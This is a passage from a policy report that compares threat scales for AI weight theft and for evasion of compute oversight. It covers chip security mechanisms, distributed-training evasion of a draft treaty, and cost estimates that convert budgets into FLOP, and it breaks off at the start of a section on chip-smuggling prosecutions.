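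Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors and describe 38 as inherited and six as new. The new ones include watching a screen over someone's shoulder, getting information from researchers through friendly conversation, and learning from former employees. The inherited vectors do not exactly match the 2024 list. Password cracking and bulk access to zero-days are missing, while seduction and front companies appear without being marked as new. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues may have merged or split some of the older entries.

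Defence changed as well. For weights, the basic strategy is to gather every copy in a few places and guard them. Nobody can do that with knowledge that many employees need for their work, so the new levels rely on compartments, which limit how much any one person or computer can reveal. The study illustrates this with a researcher who needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data:

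- With no protection, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read.
- At ISL2, her manager obtains a summary for her, and only custom keeps the rest from her.
- At ISL3, the recipe has a codeword and a list of authorised readers, and a monitoring system records the transfer of the summary.
- At ISL4, separate encryption keys protect each compartment, so an intruder who controls every computer in hers learns nothing about the recipe itself.
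- At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and security staff carry the summary between physically separate facilities.

To steal everything from a company at ISL5, an attacker needs a separate operation against each compartment, which takes more resources even for a state. Measures at this level also burden the company. They include travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and possibly living quarters on site.

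The transfer also weakened the link between an attacker's level and its chances of success. Experts judged several vectors feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampering with open-source software. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so extra skill and money help less. In 2024, tampering with software that the target builds into its own code had scored only 1 at OC1. The two judgements come from different sources, but comparing them suggests that the levels can separate attackers better for some targets than for others.

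The evidence behind the new judgements is thinner. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by correspondence, and the researchers interviewed eight experts in more depth. The researchers say in one place that experts marked each vector as feasible or not, and that the combined answers were converted to a five-point scale. Elsewhere they describe the ratings as running from 1 to 5, as in 2024. The two methods measure different things. If half of the experts call an attack feasible, they are divided about it, but the attack would not necessarily work half the time. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartments and contains no scores, so readers cannot compare the two sets of ratings vector by vector.

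Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that their framework does not determine which insights deserve protection, how much harm a particular theft would do, or which measures within a level should come first. They also did not try to assign controls to types of insight, because one insight often exists in several forms that need different protection. They consider their list of attacks incomplete and the framework a starting point. Experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether shielded rooms and similar physical measures were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential for defending against states.

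According to the study, a stolen training recipe is also of little use to a thief who lacks the compute, data and engineers to act on it, although the thief could sell it to somebody better equipped. Operational capacity measures how well an operation can take something from a defender. It does not measure how many chips the attacker can run afterwards, which is what compute oversight is meant to track.

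## Actor scales already proposed for chips and compute oversight

Researchers who study chips and compute oversight have written their own rankings, in which the adversary usually already has the hardware. A company that wants to disable a reporting feature on its own chips can work on them in private for months, whereas a thief of model weights must get past someone else's security. Three schemes published between 2024 and 2026 cover such adversaries. One sorts evaders by how much they mind being caught, and another by what kind of organisation they are. The most recent rates countermeasures separately against states and against everyone else.

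### How much an evader minds being caught

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) is a paper by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Scher and colleagues used the three researchers' development estimates for their draft treaty. The paper proposes security features on AI chips that could report how an owner uses a chip, or stop it working. With an operating licence, for example, a chip would run only while it held a current key from its maker or a regulator.

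Such a feature is useful only if it keeps working while the owner tries to defeat it. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to defeat it, including an ordinary company that wants to avoid a regulation. Many of the necessary parts already exist. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But manufacturers don't usually design these parts to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

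CNAS distinguishes three settings that need different amounts of hardening. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, restate the definitions by how much an adversary would spend and how much it wants to avoid discovery. The protections in the table come from CNAS's proposed stages for developing the technology.

| Setting | The adversary | Suitable protection |
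|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Will not spend much to defeat the feature | Existing security features, improved by firmware updates |
| Covertly adversarial | Will spend heavily but wants to avoid discovery | Chips that show lasting signs of tampering, and occasional physical inspections |
| Openly adversarial | Will spend heavily and does not mind discovery | Chips that resist tampering even if no inspector ever sees them |

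Skill does not affect the ranking. A highly skilled laboratory that could not survive a scandal belongs in the middle row, while a mediocre one whose government would welcome the tampering belongs in the bottom row. The definitions do not specify how much spending counts as heavy.

Cryptographers have a formal version of the middle row. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a model by Aumann and Lindell in which cheating does not pay if

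p × C > G

A state should be deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If it would lose ten times what it hoped to gain, any detection chance above 10 percent should deter it. An openly hostile attacker can fail and try again, but a covert one fails completely the first time somebody notices, so small chances of detection add up. A project with a 10 percent chance of exposure each month has a 47 percent chance of exposure within six months and a 92 percent chance within two years, if the months are independent.

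The post argues that members of an AI agreement would want to stay covert even in the worst case, so inspectors can plan for the middle row. This is plausible as long as members value the agreement. But C depends on whether other governments would punish a violation, and a state that expects a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage may judge G to be greater than any penalty.

The setting also depends on the rule being enforced, so one country can belong in two rows. China would have reason to hide tampering if it had signed a treaty with inspections. It has much less reason to hide tampering with chips that reached it in breach of American export controls, which it never accepted. CNAS considers export control enforcement an especially promising early use of its features, but also gives chip exports to China as its example of a more adversarial environment, where the features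 would first need substantial testing.

### Companies, non-state groups and states

Ansari sorts adversaries by the kind of organisation they are and the attacks each could realistically carry out on a chip in its possession.

Tier 1 consists of commercial actors that want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to interfere with software more than with the physical chip. Known techniques, such as preventing a chip from starting with firmware its maker has not signed, can in principle counter this. The H100 already has some of these protections, but Nvidia designed them to separate customers who share a cloud service, and they do not protect the chip from physical attack by its owner.

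Tier 2 consists of well-resourced non-state actors in countries that leave them alone. They can attack the hardware itself with commercially available equipment, but only on selected chips and not on an industrial scale. Ansari uses this tier to question the design in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which would put thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit would block some essential function until it received fresh authorisation, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie allows fewer than 40,000 transistors per circuit, so that 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Ansari thinks this allowance is tight, because makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that defences against hardware attacks take up space and power.

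Tier 3 consists of states with specialised laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits. They would have to do this one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a very capable state would do it to thousands of chips. The greater danger, as in the Defense Science Board's top two tiers, is a state that corrupts the design or the factory, because one alteration would reach a whole production run.

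A small state with no such laboratory does not fit neatly into any tier, because it lacks the abilities of Tier 3 and is neither a company nor a non-state group.

### Evidence of tampering or tamper-proof chips

Ansari argues from these tiers that chip security does not have to be perfect. Against companies and non-state groups, it only has to make breaking the rules cost more than following them. Against states, it has to ensure that an attack leaves evidence others can find later.

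The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare a state's accounts of its nuclear material with what they find on site. They also use remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The agency does not make it physically impossible for a state to divert uranium. For chips, Ansari suggests physical inspection, cutting sample chips open, and looking for inconsistencies in a registry. A registered chip that its owner cannot present would also count as evidence.

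Other proposals call for stronger security. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes chips that check their own compliance with rules set jointly by several countries. It requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even through highly sophisticated physical tampering.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes two kinds of protection that fall between these positions and ordinary hardware. Tamper evidence lets inspectors detect physical interference afterwards. Tamper responsiveness triggers an automatic reaction to interference, from erasing secret keys to permanently destroying the chip. Both have usually relied on a sealed package around the chip. AI chips are hard to seal because their powerful cooling and very fast connections to other chips have to pass through the enclosure.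 There is also little evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

Baker and colleagues are similarly pessimistic about the chips now on sale and the next generation. They report that leading outside experts have not tried to break the security of most high-performance chips, and that a serious flaw could require replacing millions of expensive chips.

The time needed is another argument for the lower standard. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate security, and Ansari cites the same researchers' estimate of a further four years before enough chips carried the features. A programme that began today would finish between 2032 and 2034. By Ansari's estimate, the few countries that dominate advanced chipmaking could lose the power to impose such features on everyone in about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or about 2036 on an optimistic one.

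The choice between tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips depends largely on whether inspectors can reach them. A mark on a sealed package is useless as evidence of tampering if the chip is in a country that refuses inspections, which is why CNAS wants tamper-proof chips as the eventual goal. Where inspections are possible, tamper evidence is a sensible standard and much closer to being achievable.

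It is weaker against the threat that Ansari considers most serious. A chip with a backdoor from the factory shows no sign of tampering, because nobody has altered it since it was made. Finding the backdoor requires auditing the design and comparing it with dissected chips, as Petrie recommends. The Soviet typewriters show how long finding an alteration can take, even when investigators have the altered machine.

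Ansari also lists ways chips differ from nuclear material. Border guards can detect radioactive material with passive sensors, but these sensors cannot detect chips. The IAEA depends on the consent of its members and cannot enforce anything by itself. The nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

### Countermeasures against states and everyone else

Neither scheme deals much with an evader who leaves the chips alone but fails to declare them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) starts from that case. Rahman, a colleague of Scher's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the draft treaty by simulating a well-resourced developer that uses distributed training. Each site stays within the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and the sites communicate over ordinary internet connections for up to two years. In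 the simulation, the developer can exceed every threshold now in law or proposed, with hardware costing from $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP to $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

Rahman then rates six countermeasures on how well they would work if a government adopted them and how much they would burden everyone who complies.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
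|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

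A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and every transfer. It works well against distributed training because spreading a run over many sites wastes compute, so the evader must keep more chips out of the registry than a single cluster would need. With location checks, a chip would also answer coded messages from servers at known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. If many chips stopped answering at once, that would alert the authorities.

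Rahman does not explain directly why the registry drops to medium against states. The likely reason is that avoiding it would require smuggling or manufacturing chips on a large scale, which a government can do far more easily than a company. Both groups could also exploit a gap in the registry, since many chips already in use cannot take the new features and newer training methods can combine old, unregistered chips with new ones.

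**Whistleblower programmes** rely on the staff who buy, install and maintain the hardware at every site, any of whom could report the project. Rahman models them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and protects them against retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, would do the same for chip export violations. These programmes could start at once because they need no new hardware. They rate low against states because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another government's project.

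Challenge inspections are visits at short notice. Rahman cites as a precedent the American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities, which ran at 18 a year. Finding one site could lead investigators to the others, but some training methods continue when individual sites drop out, so Rahman recommends visiting the whole suspected network at once. The equal ratings are surprising because a government can delay inspectors or turn them away, while a company in a cooperating country faces police with a warrant. Rahman does not explain why inspections would work equally well against both.

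The memory limit is Rahman's amendment to the draft treaty, which counts only computing speed. Some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory, and memory determines how large a model each site can hold. Fifty of Nvidia's A100 chips stay under the 16-H100 limit but have about three times the memory of 16 H100s. Rahman would require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. That would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50 percent and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites would need more staff and more purchases, which would help the other countermeasures.

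The table's bandwidth ratings need to be read with care because a high rating does not mean a measure is feasible. Bandwidth limits rate highly against non-state evaders because, in the simulation, slowing the evader's connections from 100 to 10 megabits per second would make a 10²⁵ FLOP run about 90 times as expensive. But Rahman considers the limits infeasible, since a fast connection costs almost nothing next to the hardware and there are too many customers to audit. Traffic monitoring would fail because the data is encrypted and its volume is below that of an average American home connection.

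All twelve effectiveness ratings are one person's judgement. The simulation produces costs and numbers of sites, but not the ratings, and Rahman does not define "high" or "medium". RAND's scores for weight theft at least correspond to ranges of probability and draw on a panel of experts. Ansari acknowledges that the feasibility ratings in that paper also come from one author's reading of the literature. Rahman claims that the measures together would make secret projects detectable again, but not that any one of them would defeat a determined state.

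### The same evader in different places

| Scheme | What it ranks | Levels | Numbers in the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Willingness to spend and to risk discovery | 3 | None |
| Ansari | Type of organisation and the attacks open to it | 3 | None |
| Rahman | Countermeasures, by whether the evader is a state | 2 | None for the evaders |
| Petrie | Attackers that a chip lock should withstand | 2 | $1 billion and 10,000 chips |

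The rankings can put the same two evaders in opposite orders. Suppose a company openly unlocks restricted chips, defying its regulator, while a government secretly does the same in breach of a treaty. In CNAS's scheme the company is the harder case, because the threat of discovery does not restrain it. In Ansari's the government is harder, because it has better laboratories and may have influence over the factory. Both orders are reasonable, since CNAS's settings help a planner decide whether inspections would deter evasion and Ansari's tiers indicate which attacks the hardware would face.

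Petrie uses both considerations in a short threat model. The main adversary is a well-funded non-state group that works covertly, such as a secret $1 billion project, and the harder one is a state that attacks the chips openly. Petrie does not include a state that attacks them covertly. A lock that could withstand a state's open attack would presumably stop its covert attack too, but if Ansari is right about evidence of tampering, that lock might be far more expensive than the covert case requires.

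### What goes missing without money and quantity

In the covert setting, the amount of inspection needed depends on how many chips have been altered. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and inspectors examine a random sample, recognising every altered chip they see. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they need to check about 300 chips if 1,000 are altered, but about 3,000 if only 100 are. An inspection schedule that would deter a large violation could easily miss a small one. A small violation would still matter under the draft treaty, since about 120 H100s can reach the banned level in 100 days.

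Ansari's reassurance about physical attacks has the same weakness. Editing thousands of chips one at a time may well be implausible, but editing 120 is less so, and in Rahman's simulation 32 H100s at two sites pass 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The argument that these attacks don't scale is therefore much stronger for the European and Californian thresholds than for the treaty's. The test for companies and non-state groups, that evasion should cost more than compliance, also needs figures, because complying with a reporting law takes some paperwork, whereas complying with a ban means giving up the whole model.

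Rahman gives figures for the training runs but rates all non-state evaders together. The high rating for whistleblower programmes assumes an operation with hundreds or thousands of sites. Rahman's cheapest run at 10²⁶ FLOP needs 4,706 sites and about 75,000 chips, and keeping everyone involved quiet would be very difficult. The two-site run might need only a handful of people, who could all be friends. The registry's rating has the same problem, because the larger run would hide about one in 270 of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, and the two-site run fewer than one in 600,000.

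At the prices Rahman uses, which include servers and networking, $1 billion would buy about 20,000 H100s, so a group with that budget could plausibly want to unlock the 10,000 or more chips that Petrie aims to protect. Ten thousand chips is close to the 12,000 H100s that would cross California's threshold in 100 days. A group that unlocked only 1,200 could still cross the European threshold in the same time.

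## The cyber levels restated in compute, money and concealment

The schemes written for chips mostly leave out money, but RAND (2024) set a budget for each level of weight theft. Because companies rent out AI chips by the hour, those budgets can be converted into FLOP and used to restate the cyber levels for people who evade compute oversight. The restated scale below is an original illustration based on published prices and chip speeds and on several assumptions. No government or research institute has adopted or tested it.

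### What an hour on one chip buys

Chips in a training run rarely reach their top speed, about 990 trillion FLOP per second for an H100, because they wait for data, for results from other chips and for repairs. If an H100 averages 40 percent of its top speed, one hour of its time yields

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Rents are harder to establish than speeds. S&P Global Energy, which announced daily price assessments for rented AI chips in late 2026, notes that prices vary with chip generation, provider, type of service and contract. For the H100 alone, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures for mid-October. An index of transactions at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. The calculations below use $2.74 because what buyers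 pay matters more here than what sellers ask.

At that rent, $1 million buys about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, $10 million buys 5 × 10²⁴ and $1 billion buys 5 × 10²⁶. The next table shows how the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, the size at which the European duties begin, changes with the rent. Its other figures come from *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) by EconoTimes.

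| H100 rent per hour | What the figure measures | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | $12 million |
| $2.35 | One-year contracts, March 2026 | $16 million |
| $2.74 | Neocloud transactions, October 2026 | $19 million |
| $2.95 | Implied rental price, November 2026 | $21 million |
| $3.53 | Median advertised rate, October 2026 | $25 million |

The highest cost is about twice the lowest, but the assumption about speed matters slightly more. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format, which doubles an H100's top speed. Each chip then does 2.5 times as much useful work as it does at the slower speed, so the same run costs less than $8 million and needs about 1,200 H100s for 100 days, instead of about 3,250 for 90 days. The slower speed suits an evader who lacks the engineers of a leading laboratory, but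 a very good team could do better.

GPT-4 offers a rough check on the conversion from compute to money. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $40 million at $2.74 per H100-hour. The reported cost was higher, at $78 million, as expected given that compute used to be more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the average H100 rent at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026.

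### RAND's budgets as training runs

The table below converts each operational capacity (OC) budget into FLOP, with one column for an evader who rents chips and another for one who buys them. The second column assumes that the evader runs the chips for the time RAND allows at that level, taken as three months for OC3, one year for OC4 and two years for OC5. Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000, or about $50,000 with its share of servers and networking.

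| Level | Budget | FLOP from rented chips | FLOP from purchased chips | Highest line crossed by renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ | none | none |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | none | none |
| OC3 | $1 million | 5 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² | 10²³, draft treaty's limit on fine-tuning |
| OC4 | $10 million | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴, draft treaty's ban on training |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, California's SB 53 |

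The difference between OC1, an amateur hacker, and OC2, a competent professional, is irrelevant to compute oversight because neither has the budget to reach any threshold. OC3's budget of $1 million buys far more than the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty would require approval. It would also pay for five runs at 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $190,000 each today. That is the treaty's separate limit for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Executive Order 14110 used the same figure as its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code.

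An OC3 budget falls short of the draft treaty's training ban by a factor of two, and an OC4 budget falls short of the European threshold by the same factor. These margins are too thin to rely on, because both budgets would cross the limits under the faster assumption of Scher and colleagues.

The wide gap between the OC4 and OC5 budgets is a bigger problem. The thresholds of both laws now in force fall within it, at about $19 million for the European law and $190 million for the Californian one. An analyst using RAND's levels unchanged could not distinguish a company that can cross only the European threshold from one that can cross both.

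The conversion also assumes the whole budget goes to chips. RAND's budgets cover people as well, and training a model requires trial runs and prepared data. The figures are therefore upper limits on what each budget could achieve by renting chips.

The budgets hardly limit an organisation that already owns the chips. An owner of 32,500 idle H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days for about $8 million in electricity, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than the OC4 budget, whereas renting the chips for the same run would cost $190 million. For a state with its own data centres, the infrastructure entry in RAND's definitions would matter far more than the budget.

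### Renting and owning

Buying chips costs much more than renting them for short periods. One H100 costs about $5,900 to rent for ninety days and $50,000 to buy. An evader who cannot rent without being reported therefore needs about $160 million upfront for 10²⁵ FLOP, instead of $19 million. The buyer can reuse or sell the hardware afterwards. Renting for about two years costs as much as buying, which is why the OC5 figures in the table match.

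The rental price also assumes that chips are available. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that customers had taken all the on-demand capacity, which anyone can book by the hour, for every type of AI chip, and would not give it up even as prices rose. The advertised rates from October suggest that the market had loosened by then, but 3,250 chips for three months is a large order in any market. Suppliers typically want a quarter of the price in advance for terms of three months or more. That would be nearly $5 million here, so the customer has to sign a contract and make a conspicuous bank transfer. Someone at the provider will know that a customer is renting thousands of chips, even if no law yet requires them to tell anyone.

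### Electricity, buildings and repairs

Larger runs are also easier for outsiders to notice. Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s works out at 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, about the average draw of an American home. The next table applies that rate to runs that finish in 90 days. The last column is based on Meta's Llama 3.1 run, which Rahman reports had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours.

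| FLOP in 90 days | H100s | Power with cooling | Share of the world's frontier AI chips | Expected hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.4 to 0.5 MW | 1 in 62,000 | 14 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 4 to 5 MW | 1 in 6,200 | 140 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 40 to 50 MW | 1 in 620 | 1,400 |

A site of 4 to 5 megawatts would not stand out, because commercial data centres commonly draw anything from a few megawatts to several tens. Meta's 16,384 chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts before cooling. The site would also draw at most half of the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite images become reliable. A site of 40 to 50 megawatts would draw four to five times that threshold and need a substantial grid connection, which the local electricity company would have to plan for.

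A single 10-megawatt site could do about 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A site could therefore reach the European threshold in that time while staying below the satellite mark, but it would have to exceed the mark, and so become visible, to reach the Californian threshold.

Seeing a building isn't enough to identify it, however, and the number of similar buildings is growing. S&P Global Energy quotes an estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the AI servers that manufacturers expect to ship. If that capacity were built as 50-megawatt sites, there would be more than a thousand of them, and an inspector would have to tell the one they were looking for apart from the rest.

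Repairing these failures takes work on site. At 10²⁵ FLOP, something breaks once or twice a day, and a few technicians could keep up. At 10²⁶ FLOP there are about 16 failures a day, which requires a permanent repair crew and a steady supply of spare parts. Meta has long experience of running large clusters, so an improvised operation would probably have a higher failure rate than Meta's.

### Trading size for time

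All of these figures fall if the evader is willing to wait. A run spread over two years instead of 90 days needs about an eighth of the hardware, or 400 H100s for 10²⁵ FLOP and 4,000 for 10²⁶. The 4,000 H100s would draw 5 to 6 megawatts, below the satellite detection threshold.

Each extra month a project runs is another chance for it to be discovered. Suppose a 90-day project has a 10 percent risk of discovery each month, or 27 percent over three months. If a two-year version uses an eighth of the chips and its monthly risk falls in proportion, to about 1.3 percent, the total risk is still 27 percent, so stretching the run does not reduce the chance of discovery.

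The proportion probably doesn't hold exactly, and the risk could be higher or lower than it implies. Satellites miss a small enough site, so shrinking below their limit removes that risk entirely. But a project with an eighth of the chips may still need half as many staff who know what it is for. If that left the monthly risk at 5 percent, the chance of exposure over two years would be about 71 percent. A long, small run is therefore safer from satellites but more exposed to informants. This suggests that a government relying on satellite images should worry about slow projects, while one relying on informants should worry about fast ones.

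Rahman describes the same conflict between finishing sooner and staying smaller. Under a strict treaty, Rahman expects at least some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to choose long runs. One reason is that the treaty would slow progress elsewhere. Today a two-year run is obsolete before it finishes, because competitors who start later have better chips and methods. Rahman estimates that it makes sense to train for only about four and a half months at today's rate of progress, but for about two years if the treaty held progress to a small fraction of that rate.

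### The cost of staying below the registration limits

Rahman estimates that hardware kept below every proposed registration limit could pass 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP for about $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion, respectively. These totals cover only the hardware and come from a model that extrapolates far beyond the largest published run of this type, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the lowest threshold. Rahman considers the finding that such hardware can cross the thresholds robust, but describes the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP as substantially uncertain.

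Cost rises much faster than compute in these estimates. The first tenfold increase in FLOP multiplies the cost by about 19, and the second multiplies it by more than 120. At the bottom of the range, avoiding registration adds little to the cost, and money is hardly an obstacle for a medium-sized company. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the extra cost alone would rule out nearly everyone except states and the largest technology firms.

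Few companies would have a reason to pay for concealment under present law. Rahman gives the maximum penalty under SB 53 as $1 million for a violation, while a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs around $190 million in compute. A company that wanted to avoid the duties would find not filing thousands of times cheaper than buying $3.8 billion of scattered hardware. Rahman calls the extra cost economically unpalatable today and expects that to change only if the rules become a real obstacle to development. The draft treaty's ban would be such an obstacle, and it starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, where concealment is cheapest.

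### Use, obtain, make

The Defense Science Board's ladder has a counterpart in compute, with chips in place of flaws.

| DSB tiers | In a cyber attack | In compute evasion | What the evader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Use known flaws | Use compute on the open market | Money, and a provider that does not ask or report |
| III and IV | Find unknown flaws | Obtain compute outside tracked channels | More money, and sellers and carriers willing to break rules |
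| V and VI | Create flaws | Make one's own chips | A chip industry |

At the bottom of the scale, an evader buys compute that anyone can buy and leaves out a declaration, which takes no technical skill beyond that needed to train a model. In the middle, the evader needs suppliers who will keep a sale out of the records, which takes contacts and trust rather than research. At the top, the evader gets compute without a sale, so a register of sales cannot help.

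A single modern factory for advanced chips costs upwards of $10 billion, far more than any of RAND's budgets, so an OC5 operation with $1 billion could not build one. The Defense Science Board describes its top tiers as states that can spend billions of dollars over years, which is a better fit for chipmaking. A state can also start from an existing industry. China has Huawei, whose Ascend 910C chip Rahman lists at about 60 percent of the H100's speed for a slightly higher price, so each dollar would buy a little under 60 percent as much computing speed. This would make a forbidden run more expensive but would not prevent it.

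An evader's rung on the ladder reveals less about their capability than a cyber attacker's level does. An attacker can use one flaw against thousands of machines, so a single discovery reveals a lot about what they can do. Each chip does only its own share of the work, so an evader's capability depends on how many chips they have. Someone who acquires 50 chips outside tracked channels is on the middle rung and can do about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days. A company that openly rents 30,000 chips and files no report is on the bottom rung and can do 600 times as much. An inspector can use the rung to predict which records the evader will be missing from, but not how large a model to expect.

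### Five levels of evasion

The restated scale therefore ranks evaders by the largest run they could complete, using five evasion levels (E1 to E5) with boundaries at legal thresholds. The money column gives the cost of the largest run at each level, assuming the run lasts 90 days and the chips are either rented at $2.74 an hour or bought at $50,000 each.

| Level | Compute | Money: rented or bought | Time, including preparation | People | Visible trace |
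|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Up to 10²² FLOP | $19,000 or $160,000 | Weeks to months | One or two | A cloud bill, or a few servers in an office |
| E2 | 10²² to 10²⁴ | $1.9 million or $16 million | Several months | About ten | A large cloud contract, or a server room drawing up to 0.5 MW |
| E3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | $19 million or $160 million | Six months to a year | Tens | Bulk orders and a building drawing up to 5 MW, hard to pick out by satellite |
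| E4 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | $190 million or $1.6 billion | One to two years | Hundreds | A site drawing up to 50 MW, with a grid connection and a permanent crew |
| E5 | Above 10²⁶ | More than E4, and tens of billions with own chips | Years | Thousands | Several large sites or a chip factory, concealed only with a state's help |

An evader at E2 could break the draft treaty's approval rule but not its ban. One at E3 could break the ban, one at E4 could also cross the European threshold, and one at E5 could also cross the Californian threshold in SB 53. A regulator can therefore ignore evaders below the lowest level that could break the rule it enforces. For a regulator who enforces only SB 53, that level is E5, whereas an inspector under the draft treaty would have to look for operations of about ten people.

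The compute and money columns follow from the prices and speeds above and could be wrong by a factor of two or three. The time and people columns are less reliable because they are rough judgements. The head counts start from RAND's, which rise from one person to 1,000, and can be checked independently only against the number of repairs. A small expert team might need far fewer people, particularly if it rents chips and leaves the repairs to the provider.

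If the columns place an evader at different levels, the lowest one applies, because no resource fully replaces another. A company with $200 million but no supplier cannot train anything, and a group with 4,000 chips but nobody who can run them can do little more. RAND's levels let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which works better for break-ins because a thief needs only one way in.

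The visible trace differs from the other conditions because its importance depends on who is looking. Under a reporting law with no inspectors, a 50-megawatt site does not make its owner's project harder to hide. Under a treaty with satellites and short-notice visits, the same site could lower an evader with an E4 budget to E3, unless the project slows down or a government protects it. The same organisation can therefore have different levels under different rules.

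The dollar figures will also go out of date. Rahman uses an Epoch AI estimate that AI chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year. At that pace, the cost of renting chips for 10²⁵ FLOP would fall from $19 million to $10 million, RAND's OC4 budget, in about two years. Rents do not follow the trend smoothly, though. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, and a shortage like that one makes evasion more expensive even if the law stays the same.

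### A hacking group and a company without hackers

Two hypothetical organisations show what the restatement changes. One is a criminal group of ten experienced intruders with $1 million, matching RAND's reference for OC3. The other is a property company with $100 million to spend and a few engineers who could train a model, but nobody who has ever broken into a computer.

| | Hacking group | Property company |
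|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board tier | III or IV | I |
| RAND operational capacity | OC3 | OC1 |
| FLOP if it rents chips | 5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| FLOP if it buys chips and runs them for 90 days | 6 × 10²² | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Restated level | E2 | E4 if renting, E3 if buying |

The group ranks well above the company on both cyber scales but below it on the restated scale, whether the company rents or buys compute. The group's skill at finding flaws adds nothing to its FLOP unless it steals computing time, and the company's lack of that skill doesn't hold it back.

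The reversal does not depend on the price used, because the company has 100 times as much money, while the least and most favourable assumptions about rent and speed differ by a factor of about five. A more expensive chip might move one of the two across a boundary, but it could not change their order.

Cyber levels would be a poor way to rank the company and the group for compute oversight even if the company raised its level. It could hire ten intruders for 1 percent of its funds and match the group at OC3 within months, but it could still train a model with about 100 times as much compute. RAND's scale rates operations, so the company's OC1 rank reflects what it has chosen to buy so far, and the rank would change as soon as it mounted a better operation.

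## Chip smuggling prosecutions as a test of the middle levels

The property company in that comparison is hypothetical, but American prosecutors have described real businesses that resemble it. Since late 2025 the Justice Department has announced a series of cases against people who allegedly sent Nvidia's AI chips to China without the licence that American export controls require. The accused had money and trade contacts and did not need hacking skills. They sit on the middle rung of the compute ladder, where an evader obtains chips outside the channels that governments track.

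### Three cases

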